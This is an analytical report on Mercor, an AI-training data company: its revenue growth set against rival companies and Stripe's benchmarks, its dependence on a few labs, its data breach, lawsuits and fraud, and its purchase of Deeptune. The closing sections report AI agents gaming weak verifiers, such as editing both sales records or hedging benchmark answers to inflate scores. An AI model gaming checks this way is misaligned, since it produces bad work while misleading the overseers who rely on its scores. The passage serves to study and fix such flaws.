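Sacra's *Mercor Revenue Linked to Training Cycles* explains that Mercor's customers buy projects, so much of the billing can disappear if a lab pauses its training, changes its priorities or negotiates a lower price. Meta suspended all its work with Mercor indefinitely after the March breach. A customer with an annual subscription would usually have owed the rest of the year's fee even if it had stopped using the product.

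Labs do come back, since Mercor could hardly have grown for two years if each customer had bought one batch and left. But Mercor has not published what its customers from a year ago spend now, or how much work they have already committed to buy. Software companies often report both figures, and either would help show how much Mercor's repeat business is worth.

The Information warned about this in the spring of 2025, when Foody had just announced $100 million, and advised readers not to treat the revenue of AI startups the way they once treated that of business software companies. In 2026, it used a more accurate label when it reported that Handshake was approaching $1 billion in "gross annualized revenue". The term makes clear that the figure includes the experts' pay, and it doesn't imply that customers will return.

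## Is Mercor growing faster than other AI and software companies?

Mercor is growing much faster than most AI and software companies, but it probably doesn't hold the record. Foody told Lazarus in July 2026 that going from $1 million to $2 billion in 24 months was "the fastest growth trajectory ever". Cursor and Anthropic seem to have grown by the same amount in about the same time, and Mercor's rival Handshake reached $1 billion sooner. Foody was also counting gross revenue, and Mercor's net revenue may not have reached $1 billion until October 2026.

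### Testing "the fastest growth trajectory ever"

Growing from $1 million to $2 billion in 24 months takes average growth of 37% a month. Based on Foody's earlier statements, the run rate reached $1 million in April 2024, which would mean 26 months and average growth of 34% a month. The table shows how many months each company needed after its run rate reached $1 million. Several entries are estimates.

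| Company | To $100 million | To $1 billion | To $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor (gross) | 11 | 23 or 24 | 26, or 24 by Foody's count |
| Cursor | not known | about 20 | about 23 |
| Anthropic | not known | 24 at most | 28 at most |
| Handshake's AI business (gross) | not known | about 15 | not reached by August 2026 |
| Lovable | 8 | not reached after 22 | not reached |

Cursor is an AI tool for writing code. *Inside the AI economy*, a talk at the payments company Stripe's 2026 conference, says Cursor hit a $1 billion run rate in under two years and $2 billion three months later. The speaker didn't say when the two years began, but it must have been after Cursor's launch in March 2023, because *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese history of the company by 鲍, dates the $1 billion to late 2025. The history also says Cursor took 12 months to reach its first $1 million. If those months ran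 from the launch, Cursor went from $1 million in March 2024 to $2 billion in February 2026, one month quicker than Foody's figure for Mercor. The March 2024 date is uncertain, so Cursor may have taken a few months longer.

Anthropic went from zero in January 2023 to $1 billion two years later, according to the same Stripe talk. Its run rate was about $9 billion by the end of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO*. If it grew at a constant percentage rate during 2025, it would have passed $2 billion around the end of April, 28 months after January 2023. Anthropic took some of those months to reach its first $1 million, so the stretch Foody is measuring probably took it about two years as well.

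Anthropic's growth then sped up, and its run rate reached $47 billion in May 2026, five times its level at the end of 2025. Mercor's run rate grew about 2.6-fold in the first half of 2026, from a base one-twelfth the size. Anthropic's figures include the share of sales that its cloud providers keep, but that can't explain such a large difference in growth.

Actual revenue also supports Anthropic's run rate better than it supports Mercor's $2 billion, which was based on June alone. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). That is about $67 billion a year, which fits a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July and about $71 billion at the end of September. The September figure is calculated from TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026), which reports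 a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion during that month.

Mercor and Anthropic have grown at almost the same rate year on year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose 1,127%, or about twelvefold, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was ten to twelve times its level a year earlier. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than 40 times Mercor's second-quarter revenue, and companies usually find it harder to keep growing this fast as they get bigger.

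Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds apps from a conversation with the user, also has a "fastest ever" claim. In July 2025 it announced that it had gone from $1 million to $100 million in eight months, which Silicon Canals called the quickest such climb by any software company. Mercor had taken 11 months. Lovable reached $200 million in November and $400 million in February 2026, according to Founded, so it was still ahead of Mercor 15 months after its first $1 million. Its growth then slowed, and it was at $500 million in June (Stan, 2026, *Lovable*) and $600 million in late September (Constantin, 2026, *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*). Mercor took 17 months to reach $500 million, while Lovable took about 19. Lovable's claim is about reaching $100 million and Foody's is about reaching $2 billion, so each company cites the milestone that favors it.

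The comparison also depends on the starting point. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, passed a $1 billion run rate on 25 September 2026, 32 months after its founding (Cognition, 2026). Mercor took about three years from its founding to reach the same run rate.

Handshake is the most useful comparison because it sells the same thing to the same customers as Mercor, and both count expert pay in their revenue. Handshake's AI-training run rate was between $5 million and $10 million in spring 2025, a few months after it entered the business, and nearly $1 billion a year later, according to The Information. If Mercor grew steadily in 2024, its run rate was in the same $5 million to $10 million range in about August or September of that year, and it took another 18 to 20 months to reach $1 billion.

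Handshake had a head start. It already ran a career network, which now has 30 million users, while Mercor had to build its pool of experts from nothing. Handshake also entered a market where labs were already buying. Even so, any claim about the fastest growth "ever" has to take Handshake into account, because it is a direct competitor.

Mercor has since pulled ahead of Handshake. In April 2026 Handshake was just under $1 billion and Mercor just over it, according to Augment's *Handshake*, a page that summarizes news about the company. By June Mercor's figure had doubled. On 31 August Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, still put his AI business at about $1 billion, though he said he could already see $2 billion ahead. Huxiu's *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商* (2026) reports his remarks from a podcast. Lord may have been using an old round number, but if he wasn't, Handshake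 barely grew during the months when Mercor grew fastest.

### What Stripe measures

All these companies are famous because they grew quickly. The best public source for comparing Mercor with more ordinary businesses is Stripe, which processes online payments for more than five million of them. Stripe records when a business took its first payment and how much its customers have paid since, so it doesn't have to rely on founders' posts on X.

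In its first widely reported comparison, in 2024, Stripe compared the 100 highest-grossing private AI companies using its platform on 31 July of that year with 100 promising companies from July 2018 that sold software by subscription, known as software as a service (SaaS), according to Indie Hackers, a website for startup founders. The median AI company reached $1 million of annualized revenue 11 months after its first sale, compared with nearly 15 months for the median SaaS company, according to the venture capital firm Wing, citing the Financial Times.

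Mercor was not obviously faster than that at the start. It was serving customers by mid-2023 and reached $1 million sometime between the end of that year and April 2024, so its first million took roughly 6 to 15 months, and it began to outgrow the group only after that.

Stripe's annual letter, published in early 2025, moved the milestone up to $5 million. The median time to reach it was 24 months for the top 100 AI companies by revenue in 2024, against 37 months for the top 100 SaaS companies of 2018. These figures are sometimes quoted with the wrong milestone, as in TBPN Digest (2025), which says that the AI companies took 24 months to reach $100 million. The mistake probably comes from the letter's next sentence, which says that Cursor "raced to over $100 million". The same digest says this took Cursor about three years. If the median company had taken only two, Cursor would have been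 slower than the median and an odd example of fast growth. FF News carries the text of Stripe's announcement, which confirms the $5 million figure.

Mercor's run rate had probably reached $5 million by August 2024, at most about 20 months after its first sale and a few months faster than the AI median. Anyone using the misquoted version would compare Mercor's 11 months from $1 million to $100 million with a median of 24 months and conclude that Mercor was only twice as fast as its peers.

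Both studies chose companies that had already succeeded, so a new AI company should not expect to match their medians. A startup that took three years to reach $1 million, or never did, had little chance of being among the 100 highest-grossing AI companies of 2024. The AI companies in the 2024 comparison may also have been selected more strictly than the SaaS companies, since "highest-grossing" is a stricter test than "promising", and this could explain some of the gap between the two groups.

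### Stripe's figures for 2026

Stripe's next annual letter, published in February 2026, covered every kind of new business on its platform. Stripe said that businesses that joined in 2025 grew about 50% faster than those that joined in 2024, and that twice as many reached $10 million of annual recurring revenue within three months of launch. It didn't say how many reached that mark, so the increase could have been from 5 companies to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. *More startups are hitting $10M ARR in 3 months than ever before* (Bort, 2026) adds that investors care more about whether customers stay than about how quickly they arrive.

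Stripe's more recent milestone figures cover much smaller companies, those set up through its Atlas service. Atlas startups that earned $100,000 within six months took 108 days to do so in 2025, down from 121 in 2024. The typical startup incorporated in 2025 earned 39% more in its first six months than its 2024 counterpart. The increase was 52% at the 90th percentile and 18% at the 10th, so the strongest startups are moving further ahead of the rest.

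In a conference talk in spring 2026, Maia Josebachvili, who runs Stripe's sales to AI companies, said the top AI companies had grown 120% in 2025 and 175% so far in 2026. She described the second figure as nearly tripling in a year, so it is presumably an annual rate. She didn't say how many companies counted as "top". Stripe's top group slightly more than doubled in 2025, while Mercor's run rate rose about 22-fold by Sacra's estimates.

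The newest and broadest measure is the Stripe AI Index, which Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, presented on 19 November. It follows payments to nearly 20,000 businesses whose main product depends on AI, and Stripe compares it with a similar index of SaaS companies. That one covers about 72,000 businesses a week, according to Tedeschi's *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS* (2026). These are the results for the year to 8 November 2026:

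| | AI businesses | SaaS businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Total payments | up 103% | up 33% |
| Median business | up 41% | up 15% |

AI businesses' payments grew at an annual rate of about 80% over the last 13 weeks of the period, down from 140% a few months earlier.

Mercor's run rate was probably between $780 million and $910 million in late October 2025. If Sacra is right that it had reached $3 billion a year later, it more than tripled while the AI total doubled. Its recent pace is harder to judge. Sacra's estimate implies annual growth of nearly 240% between June and October, but Mercor's own forecast to investors, $2.8 billion by the end of the year, implies only 96%, not far above the 80% for AI businesses as a whole.

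Stripe's index includes only payments that Stripe handles, and a lab that owes Mercor tens of millions of dollars may well pay by bank transfer. The index also limits each business to 5% of the total each week. Suppose one company received 40% of all payments and tripled in size while everyone else grew by half. Total payments would rise by 110%, but the index would rise by only about 58% because that company's weight would be cut to 5%. The limit keeps one very large company from obscuring changes at thousands of others, but it also makes the index understate the growth of AI spending whenever the largest companies grow fastest, as Anthropic did in early 2026.

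The median has a different weakness because Stripe calculates it, for each pair of weeks, only from businesses that took payments in both. A company drops out once its last customer leaves, so the 41% is typical of businesses that are still making sales, and the typical AI startup has probably done worse.

### Mercor's growth on net revenue

Comparing Mercor with SaaS companies is misleading, even with better data, because Mercor needs more expert hours for almost every extra task it sells. Lovable, which reached $400 million with 146 employees, can serve another thousand customers without hiring another thousand people.

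Gross billings can also grow faster than subscriptions. A software company usually reaches $2 billion by signing up thousands of customers, while Mercor can do so through much larger orders from a few labs, provided it can find the experts.

Mercor's net revenue has grown slightly faster than its gross revenue because the share of billings it keeps has risen. Net revenue is smaller, though, so Mercor reaches each dollar milestone later by that measure. The dates below assume that Mercor kept 27% of billings through 2025 and 33% from the second quarter of 2026.

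| Run rate | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | April 2024 | about July 2024 |
| $100 million | March 2025 | about August 2025 |
| $1 billion | March or April 2026 | October 2026, if Sacra's estimate is right |
| $2 billion | June 2026 | not yet reached |

After subtracting experts' pay, Mercor's run rate took about 13 months to go from $1 million to $100 million, compared with eight for Lovable. It took 27 months to reach $1 billion, compared with about 20 for Cursor and at most 24 for Anthropic. To reach a net $2 billion, Mercor would need to bill customers $6 billion a year. When Foody made his claim, Mercor's net run rate was about $660 million, 23 months after it first reached $1 million. Lovable was at $600 million after 22 months, so the two companies' growth looks very similar on this measure.

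Foody could fairly object that this subtracts Mercor's largest cost but not other companies'. Lovable, Cursor and Anthropic all have to pay for computing out of their revenue. 鲍 reports that Cursor's gross margin was negative for a long time, so serving its customers cost more than they paid. Mercor was keeping about a third of its billings. Measured by money left after direct costs, Mercor would have beaten Cursor easily, even though Cursor may have reached $2 billion in revenue first.

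Handshake, like Mercor, pays experts 60 to 70% of what it bills. Huxiu puts Handshake's net revenue from AI training at about $300 million a year. By June, Mercor was keeping more than twice that, although it had taken longer than Handshake to reach its first $1 billion in billings.

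## Who pays Mercor, and could that revenue disappear?

A few AI labs pay for almost everything Mercor sells, and they can stop ordering at short notice. Meta stopped in April 2026, after hackers stole data from Mercor, and has reportedly since ended the relationship permanently. Mercor's revenue still doubled that spring because other labs bought more. At June's pace, Mercor was keeping $660 million a year. If it lost a customer that accounted for a quarter of billings, it would keep about $165 million less, while most of its salaries and other overheads would stay the same.

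### Where the 91% comes from

Foundation model companies paid Mercor about $559 million in the first half of 2026, roughly 91% of its $614 million in revenue. According to The Information, Mercor told potential investors that its top customers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with two newer labs, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

How much each of these customers paid is not public. If the five had shared the $559 million equally, each would have supplied 18% of Mercor's revenue. But Reflection AI and Thinking Machines are much smaller than the other three, so at least one of the big labs probably supplied more. A customer worth 25% of billings is a reasonable case to test, though the largest customer's share could be well above or below that.

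### What the hackers took

In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI models. The code collected passwords and access keys from companies that installed it. Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg said the company was "one of thousands" affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor told the affected experts in a letter, *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data from them.

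An extortion gang called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility and offered the data for sale on Telegram. It said it had as much as four terabytes, including source code and database records. The samples it posted appeared to contain Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Lapsus$ had reason to exaggerate the amount because it was selling the data, and Mercor gave no figure in its letter or public update.

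The personal data may be very sensitive. A class action filed in April alleges that the hackers took tax and banking details, passport scans, interview recordings and facial biometrics, Lazarus reports. A Wall Street Journal article excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also mentions screenshots of contractors' computers.

Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June, after an investigation with Google's security firm Mandiant and others. It said that of nearly five million experts, "only a very limited subset had sensitive information affected", that it had no evidence that anyone had used the data for fraud, and that the breach had not affected employee data. Mercor offered the affected experts two years of free credit monitoring.

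Whether the number is "very limited" depends on what Mercor compares it with. ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that one lawsuit, filed on 1 April, proposes a class of more than 40,000 people, which is less than 1% of five million. But most of the five million have probably never done paid work for Mercor, which needs bank and tax details only from people who have. Forbes put the number of experts Mercor had recruited at 50,000. If the plaintiffs are right, the breach could fit Mercor's description and still have affected most of the people who have worked for the company. However, the 40,000 is an early figure from one side in a lawsuit, and Mercor has not published its own count.

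Labs also worried about exposing their training plans, which their orders reveal. The same concern had made some of them leave Scale AI. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), drawing on Wired's reporting, warned that the hackers might have obtained details of how leading models are trained. OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. Mercor later said that the effect on customer information was "very limited", because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. That wording suggests that some customer information did get out, but nobody has said publicly what it was.

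### Did every lab stay?

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely in early April. Yet Mercor wrote in its June update that every frontier lab had given it more work since the spring, and Foody repeated the claim to Lazarus two weeks later. He also told her that every company in the "Magnificent Seven" except Tesla was a customer. The other six are Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, so he was still counting Meta.

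Meta had not resumed work with Mercor by 22 July, according to 茄子. After the June update, the cybersecurity news site Teiss reported in *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* that Meta said it had ended its work with Mercor as part of a security review. Teiss neither quotes nor dates Meta's statement, but nothing suggests that Meta has returned.

Foody's claim is true only if "every frontier lab" excludes Meta, which trains large models and was a big Mercor customer. The claim is more believable if it covers only the labs that stayed with Mercor. Mercor billed about $167 million in June, roughly double its monthly level before the spring. If Meta had been buying $12 million of work a month out of a total of $80 million, the other customers' spending would have had to rise from $68 million to $167 million within about three months, so the remaining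 labs must have bought far more than before.

Lazarus suggests that labs are either loyal to Mercor or have nowhere else to go at this scale. The second explanation seems more likely. Handshake was also selling close to $1 billion of AI training work a year by then, so labs had at least one other large supplier, but they probably stayed with Mercor in the spring of 2026 because demand was rising so fast that they needed both. If demand fell, labs might no longer need both and could drop Mercor.

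### The contractors' lawsuits

Contractors began suing within days of the breach. At least four class actions were filed in the federal court for the Northern District of California in April, according to HR Dive. By 23 April there were at least seven, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

Some of the claims are about weak security, while others challenge how Mercor runs its business. Plaintiffs say it monitored contractors as they worked, shared their data with clients and used recordings of their interviews to train AI without telling them clearly enough. One suit alleges that Mercor broke federal rules by passing background checks and other vetting data to its partners. Mercor denies the allegations, calls them speculative and says it complies with the law, Teiss reports.

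Many of these claims may never reach a jury. Mercor's agreement with its workers contains an arbitration clause, according to ClaimsHero, a law firm looking for clients among the contractors. If judges enforce it, contractors would have to bring their claims individually before a private arbitrator. This usually favors the company, unless thousands file at once and the company has to pay fees on every case. No ruling or settlement appears in the available reports.

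Mercor could probably afford to settle. Paying $1,000 to each of 40,000 people would cost $40 million, about what Mercor kept every three weeks at June's pace. The suits over its business practices could do more lasting damage. If Mercor had to stop monitoring contractors' screens or sharing vetting data, it would find it harder to prove to labs that the right person did the work.

### Fraud on the Anthropic account

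Early in 2026 Foody told staff at a company meeting that an employee had embezzled money. Mercor fired the employee, an early hire who led the Anthropic account, according to Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026). Former colleagues told Forbes that he had signed up his father and brother as experts and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in "bonus" payments. In late December 2025, someone noticed that Mercor had paid contractors more than it had billed Anthropic on several projects, which exposed the scheme.

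Hagberg told Forbes that Mercor had recovered the money and that customers had lost nothing. Two of Forbes' sources said Anthropic had not known about it.

A former employee gave a somewhat different account in Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*. The project needed someone with PhD-level knowledge of computer science, and the manager's father, the only such expert he knew, did most of the work. Mercor's payroll system could not pay contractors daily, so the manager often paid them through Venmo, a payment app, and recorded the payments as special bonuses. The former employee said most of the early staff knew and joked about this. Hagberg said the founders did not know.

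The sum was small for a company that billed about $361 million in 2025. But Anthropic was paying for experts Mercor had vetted, and by either account a manager could put his own relatives on the project. Mercor also seems to have had no routine check comparing what it paid on a project with what it billed.

Forbes also reports that employees suspected North Korean operatives were working as Mercor contractors, using stolen credentials to pass its identity checks. The sources are unnamed, and the number of people involved is unknown. If the employees were right, Mercor may have made payments that US sanctions forbid, and the operatives may have seen what labs were training their models to do.

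### If a quarter of billings went

Labs can leave a supplier quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale AI within days of Meta's investment in Scale. Scale met only a small fraction of OpenAI's data needs, and OpenAI was already using it less, according to Fortune (2025). A lab that buys from several suppliers can drop one without stopping its training.

The table below shows what would happen if Mercor lost a customer worth 25% of billings at June's pace. It assumes Mercor keeps 33% of every customer's payments. It also uses the low estimate of $320 million a year for salaries and running AI models, which assumes 400 employees.

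| Per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Billings | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Expert pay and other direct costs | $1,340 million | $1,005 million |
| Net revenue | $660 million | $495 million |
| Salaries and AI models | $320 million | $320 million |
| Left for everything else | $340 million | $175 million |

Net revenue would fall by 25%, the same as billings, because Mercor stops paying the experts when the work stops. This is an advantage of using contractors, and it puts much of the risk on them. But Mercor would still have to pay its own staff, so the money left over would fall by almost half. With 800 employees and the same spending per person, Mercor would go from $20 million left over to $145 million short. It could offset some of the drop by cutting staff, and some of its spending on AI models would fall with the work.

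The loss also depends on which customer leaves, because very large customers can often negotiate lower prices. If Mercor kept only 25% of this customer's payments, the customer's departure would reduce what Mercor keeps by $125 million a year instead of $165 million. If it kept 40%, the reduction would be $200 million.

The remaining customers would have to increase their orders by a third to make up for the loss and bring billings back to $2 billion. That would take about five months at the 6% monthly growth implied by Mercor's forecast for the second half of 2026. If demand stayed flat, billings would not recover.

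### What happened to Appen

The closest precedent is Appen, an Australian company that used a large crowd of part-time workers to label images, transcribe speech and rate search results for technology companies. CNBC reported that Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon had supplied about 80% of its revenue. Appen's annual results, in US dollars, show how quickly the business shrank.

| Year | Revenue | Change |
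|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $447 million | |
| 2022 | $388 million | down 13% |
| 2023 | $273 million | down 30% |
| 2024 | $234 million | down 14% |

In January 2024 Appen told the Australian stock exchange that Google would end its contract that March. Appen had not known the decision was coming. Google had paid it $82.8 million in 2023, 30% of Appen's revenue, at a gross margin of 26%, so losing the contract cost Appen about $22 million a year in gross profit. Appen's shares had already fallen more than 95% since their 2020 peak.

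Appen's steepest fall in revenue, however, came in 2023, while Google was still a customer. Its large customers had been ordering less for two years, which hurt Appen more than Google's departure did. Appen's business with other customers grew in 2024, after Google had left. Signs of trouble at Mercor would therefore include smaller orders from labs that stay, as well as the loss of a lab. If Mercor's billings fell by 39%, as Appen's revenue did between 2021 and 2023, they would drop from $2 billion to about $1.2 billion, and Mercor would keep around $400 million.

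Mercor is in a stronger position than Appen was. It sells the work of lawyers and doctors, who are harder to replace than people rating search results, and its sales are growing very fast. But Appen also grew quickly for years by selling what technology companies wanted. Then AI developers began to want expert work more than simple labels, which helped companies like Mercor. Another change in how labs train models could hurt Mercor as that one hurt Appen.

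### Labs could hire the experts themselves

If a lab spends $500 million a year with Mercor, Mercor keeps about $165 million after paying the experts. That would pay for 550 recruiters, project managers and engineers at $300,000 each, more than Mercor's entire staff by Sacra's count. The largest labs could therefore afford to build their own version of Mercor. A lab that spends $20 million a year would save at most $6.6 million by doing so, which would not pay for much of a recruiting operation.

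Labs already have some of what they would need to hire experts without Mercor. Mercor says that many customers have its experts work on the customers' own platforms, so those labs can presumably see who does the work well. Their contracts with Mercor may forbid them from hiring those experts directly, but the contracts are private.

Mercor's best protection is that labs order in bursts. A lab may need 300 tax lawyers for six weeks and none for the rest of the year. Mercor can offer those lawyers work from another customer, while a lab that hired them directly would have to let them go and find them again later. Mercor also pays thousands of contractors and handles their complaints, a service that is probably worth something to labs, given the lawsuits.

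The temptation will grow if Mercor meets its own forecasts. Mercor would keep $230 million of a $500 million account at the 46% gross margin it expects in 2027, and $280 million at the 56% it expects in 2030.

### Models could write the tasks

Models now do much of the grading that people once did, including in Mercor's own agent benchmark. Mercor grew throughout this change because a grading model needs a rubric, and experts write the rubrics. A model that could write good tasks and rubrics by itself would be a greater danger to Mercor.

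Revenue could fall even if that happens gradually. Suppose an AI model drafts each rubric and the expert's time falls from ten hours to five. If Mercor bills by the hour, the lab would have to order twice as many rubrics to keep Mercor's billings the same. So far labs have kept wanting more expert work, partly because they need harder tasks as their models improve. This helps Mercor as long as experts can still write tasks that the best models fail.

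茄子 reports that some researchers think simulated workplaces could replace human feedback in certain areas, because a model can learn from whether it finished the job. Models already learn programming partly this way. Mercor maintains that human experts remain irreplaceable in complicated, high-stakes fields such as law. That may be true for some time, but 91% of its revenue comes from the companies working hardest to automate this kind of judgment.

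A method that cut the need for experts would also be harder for Mercor to recover from than losing one customer. When Meta left, other labs could still buy more. Such a method would probably spread to all the major labs within months, and they would reduce their orders at about the same time.

### Selling to everyone else

Mercor wants to depend less on the labs that build foundation models by selling to other companies. In its fundraising documents, as 茄子 summarizes them, it forecasts that AI startups and large companies will together bring in more revenue than these labs by 2028, and that the labs will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030. The documents list the corporate card provider Ramp, the investment manager Blue Owl and the bank Citi as customers, but how much they pay is not public.

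In his November announcement, Foody explained why such companies might need Mercor. A business can take an open model, which anyone may download, and train it further for its own work at a fraction of what a frontier lab spends. This requires training data, as well as tests based on the business's own procedures, and Mercor sells both. Foody said that large technology companies, developers of open models, application makers and Fortune 500 companies were already adopting what Mercor had built for the labs.

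Nvidia, which also invested in Mercor in November, is the best-known example. It has used Mercor's data for Nemotron, its family of open models. Nvidia is a large customer outside the labs that dominate Mercor's sales, but it may not diversify the business much. It buys the data to train general-purpose models, as OpenAI does, so a method that made expert data less useful would affect both. It is also unclear whether Mercor counts Nvidia as a foundation model company. If it doesn't, sales to Nvidia would help Mercor meet its forecast but leave it almost as dependent on companies that train large models.

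The forecast requires very fast growth from other customers. If their 9% share held in June, they were paying about $180 million a year and the foundation model labs about $1.82 billion. Even if the labs' spending stayed flat, the other customers' spending would have to grow tenfold to overtake it. To do that in two years, it would have to more than triple each year. For the labs' share to fall below a third by 2030, the other customers would have to spend over $3.6 billion a year, twenty times the June rate. If the labs spend more, the others will have to grow even faster.

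Mercor's dependence on labs could also fall because the labs buy less. If they cut their orders by 90% and everyone else bought the same amount as before, the labs would supply about half of revenue, and Mercor would be a much smaller company. So the labs' share of revenue is a poor measure of progress by itself, and investors would need to see how many dollars the other customers spend.

Selling to banks and other large companies may take longer than selling to labs. Labs already know how to use a set of tasks to train a model, but many businesses would have to learn. A bank may also need only a few tests, while a lab needs thousands. Banks check their suppliers' security closely. To build tests from a bank's real work, Mercor would need to handle some of its internal procedures and documents, and the bank's security staff will want to know what happened in March.

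## What does Deeptune build, and why did Mercor buy it?

Deeptune builds copies of business software where AI agents can practice office work. Mercor's experts already wrote tasks and scoring rules for such practice, so buying Deeptune let Mercor sell labs the complete product. Mercor could have afforded to stay a customer or build the software itself, so the better reasons for the deal are speed and control over a supplier that a rival might have bought.

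### The three parts of an environment

Foody explained when he announced the deal that a reinforcement learning environment has three parts: software, tasks and verifiers. The agent works in the software, which might be a copy of Salesforce, a program companies use to track customers and sales. The tasks are what the agent has to get done there, and the verifiers check whether it succeeded. One copied application can support hundreds of tasks, according to Barber and Denain, who collected the views of 18 people at labs and environment startups for the research group Epoch AI.

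Training in the real program would be impractical, because an agent has to attempt each task many times from the same starting point. In *SCUBA* (2025), which tests agents on real Salesforce practice accounts, fully resetting an account means creating a new one. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUA-Gym* that real websites also require logins and limit how fast a visitor can act. A copy of the program avoids these problems, and many agents can use it at once without seeing each other's changes.

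A copy also lets the verifier read everything the program stores. This matters because, according to *OpenComputer* (2026), the proof that an agent finished a task is often in stored data that never appears on the screen.

### Correcting a sales record

Suppose a salesperson typed $84,000 for a deal when the signed contract is for $48,000. The agent must make the record match the contract. The customer has two open deals, so the agent also has to work out which one is wrong.

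1. The environment resets. It loads a saved set of company records, with the wrong amount in place and the contract attached.
2. The agent finds the customer, reads the contract, opens the right deal, changes the amount to $48,000 and saves it.
3. The verifier reads the stored records. It checks that this deal now says $48,000 and that every other record is unchanged.
4. The verifier returns a score of 1 if both checks pass and 0 if either fails.
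5. The agent makes several more attempts from the same starting point, and the training procedure uses all the scores to adjust the model.

The adjustment depends on how each attempt did compared with the others. Wang and colleagues use a common formula:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. One update changes the model only slightly, so a lab repeats this over thousands of tasks.

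Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that a model completes at least 2 to 3% of the time, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. One suggested dropping a task once the model completes it about 70% of the time.

### When the verifier accepts bad work

If the verifier checks only that the deal that needed correcting is now listed at $48,000, an agent that can't tell which deal is wrong could change both and still pass.

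| What the agent did | Attempts | Score from the full check | Score from the weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the right deal only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed both deals | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Left the wrong amount in place | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the weak check, five attempts succeed, all with the same advantage. Three of them damaged a correct record, so the model learns the careless method along with the right one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows mathematically when training like this raises the average score but makes the model worse at the real task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named it a top concern.

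In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Salesforce researchers Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) describe a similar mistake in a simulated customer system, where an agent completed a $15.50 purchase twice. The agent's reply to the customer was acceptable, and it passed the checks on its actions and their order. Only the check of the final records caught the error, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Across 16 AI systems, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the full check, about one in ten of the runs where the reply counted toward the result.

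Public environments have many weak verifiers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks in which AI models could pass 22% without doing the work. The researchers had asked the models to look for shortcuts, so models would probably find fewer in ordinary use. But bad work does get into training data. For *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Rajan used AI models to check examples from two public collections used to train coding agents. The models judged 6.9% of the examples from one and 5.4% from the other to be wrong fixes that the tests had rewarded, but no person labeled the cases. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to get wrong work past the first verifier, and the researchers had to fix the verifier.

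Most of this evidence comes from programming and command-line tasks, and Deeptune's error rate is not public.

In early July 2026, just as it was buying Deeptune, Mercor found a weakness in how it scored its agent benchmark. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. The rubrics checked whether the right answer appeared, so listing alternatives improved a model's chances. Mercor's grading model had agreed with human experts 98.5% of the time, but that showed only that it applied the rubrics correctly, not that the rubrics were sound.

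Fixing this took a lot of human work. Experts audited the tasks three times, and Mercor's researchers labeled 1,407 rubric items by hand to develop a grader that gives hedged answers a score of zero. The new grader detects far more hedging, but it also wrongly rejects 8.0% of good answers to rubric items, up from 5.3%.

### Deeptune before the sale

Deeptune had about 20 people in New York when it raised $43 million in March 2026. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the Series A round, usually a startup's first large one. Other backers included the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown and Foody (Lazarus, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune’s $43M Series A*). According to the company, its staff had come from Anthropic, Scale AI, Palantir and other technology companies.

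Deeptune simulates the work of accountants, customer support staff and the engineers who keep software running, across programs such as Slack and Salesforce, so that AI models can practice it. It said it had built hundreds of these "training gyms" for leading labs. Tim Lupo, its co-founder and chief executive, compares them to flight simulators. He says an airline wouldn't let someone fly a plane after only reading books about it, and a model trained only on text about office work needs practice too.

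Foody says the team recreated hundreds of business applications in two years. Even 200 would mean about two a week, which is very fast for such a small company. AI models may have written much of the code, or many of the copies may include only the functions an agent needs. Neither would be a problem if the copies behave like the real software in the ways that matter for training. But a lab researcher warned Barber and Denain that the market is full of buggy website copies that are useless for training, so the number of applications is weak evidence of their quality.

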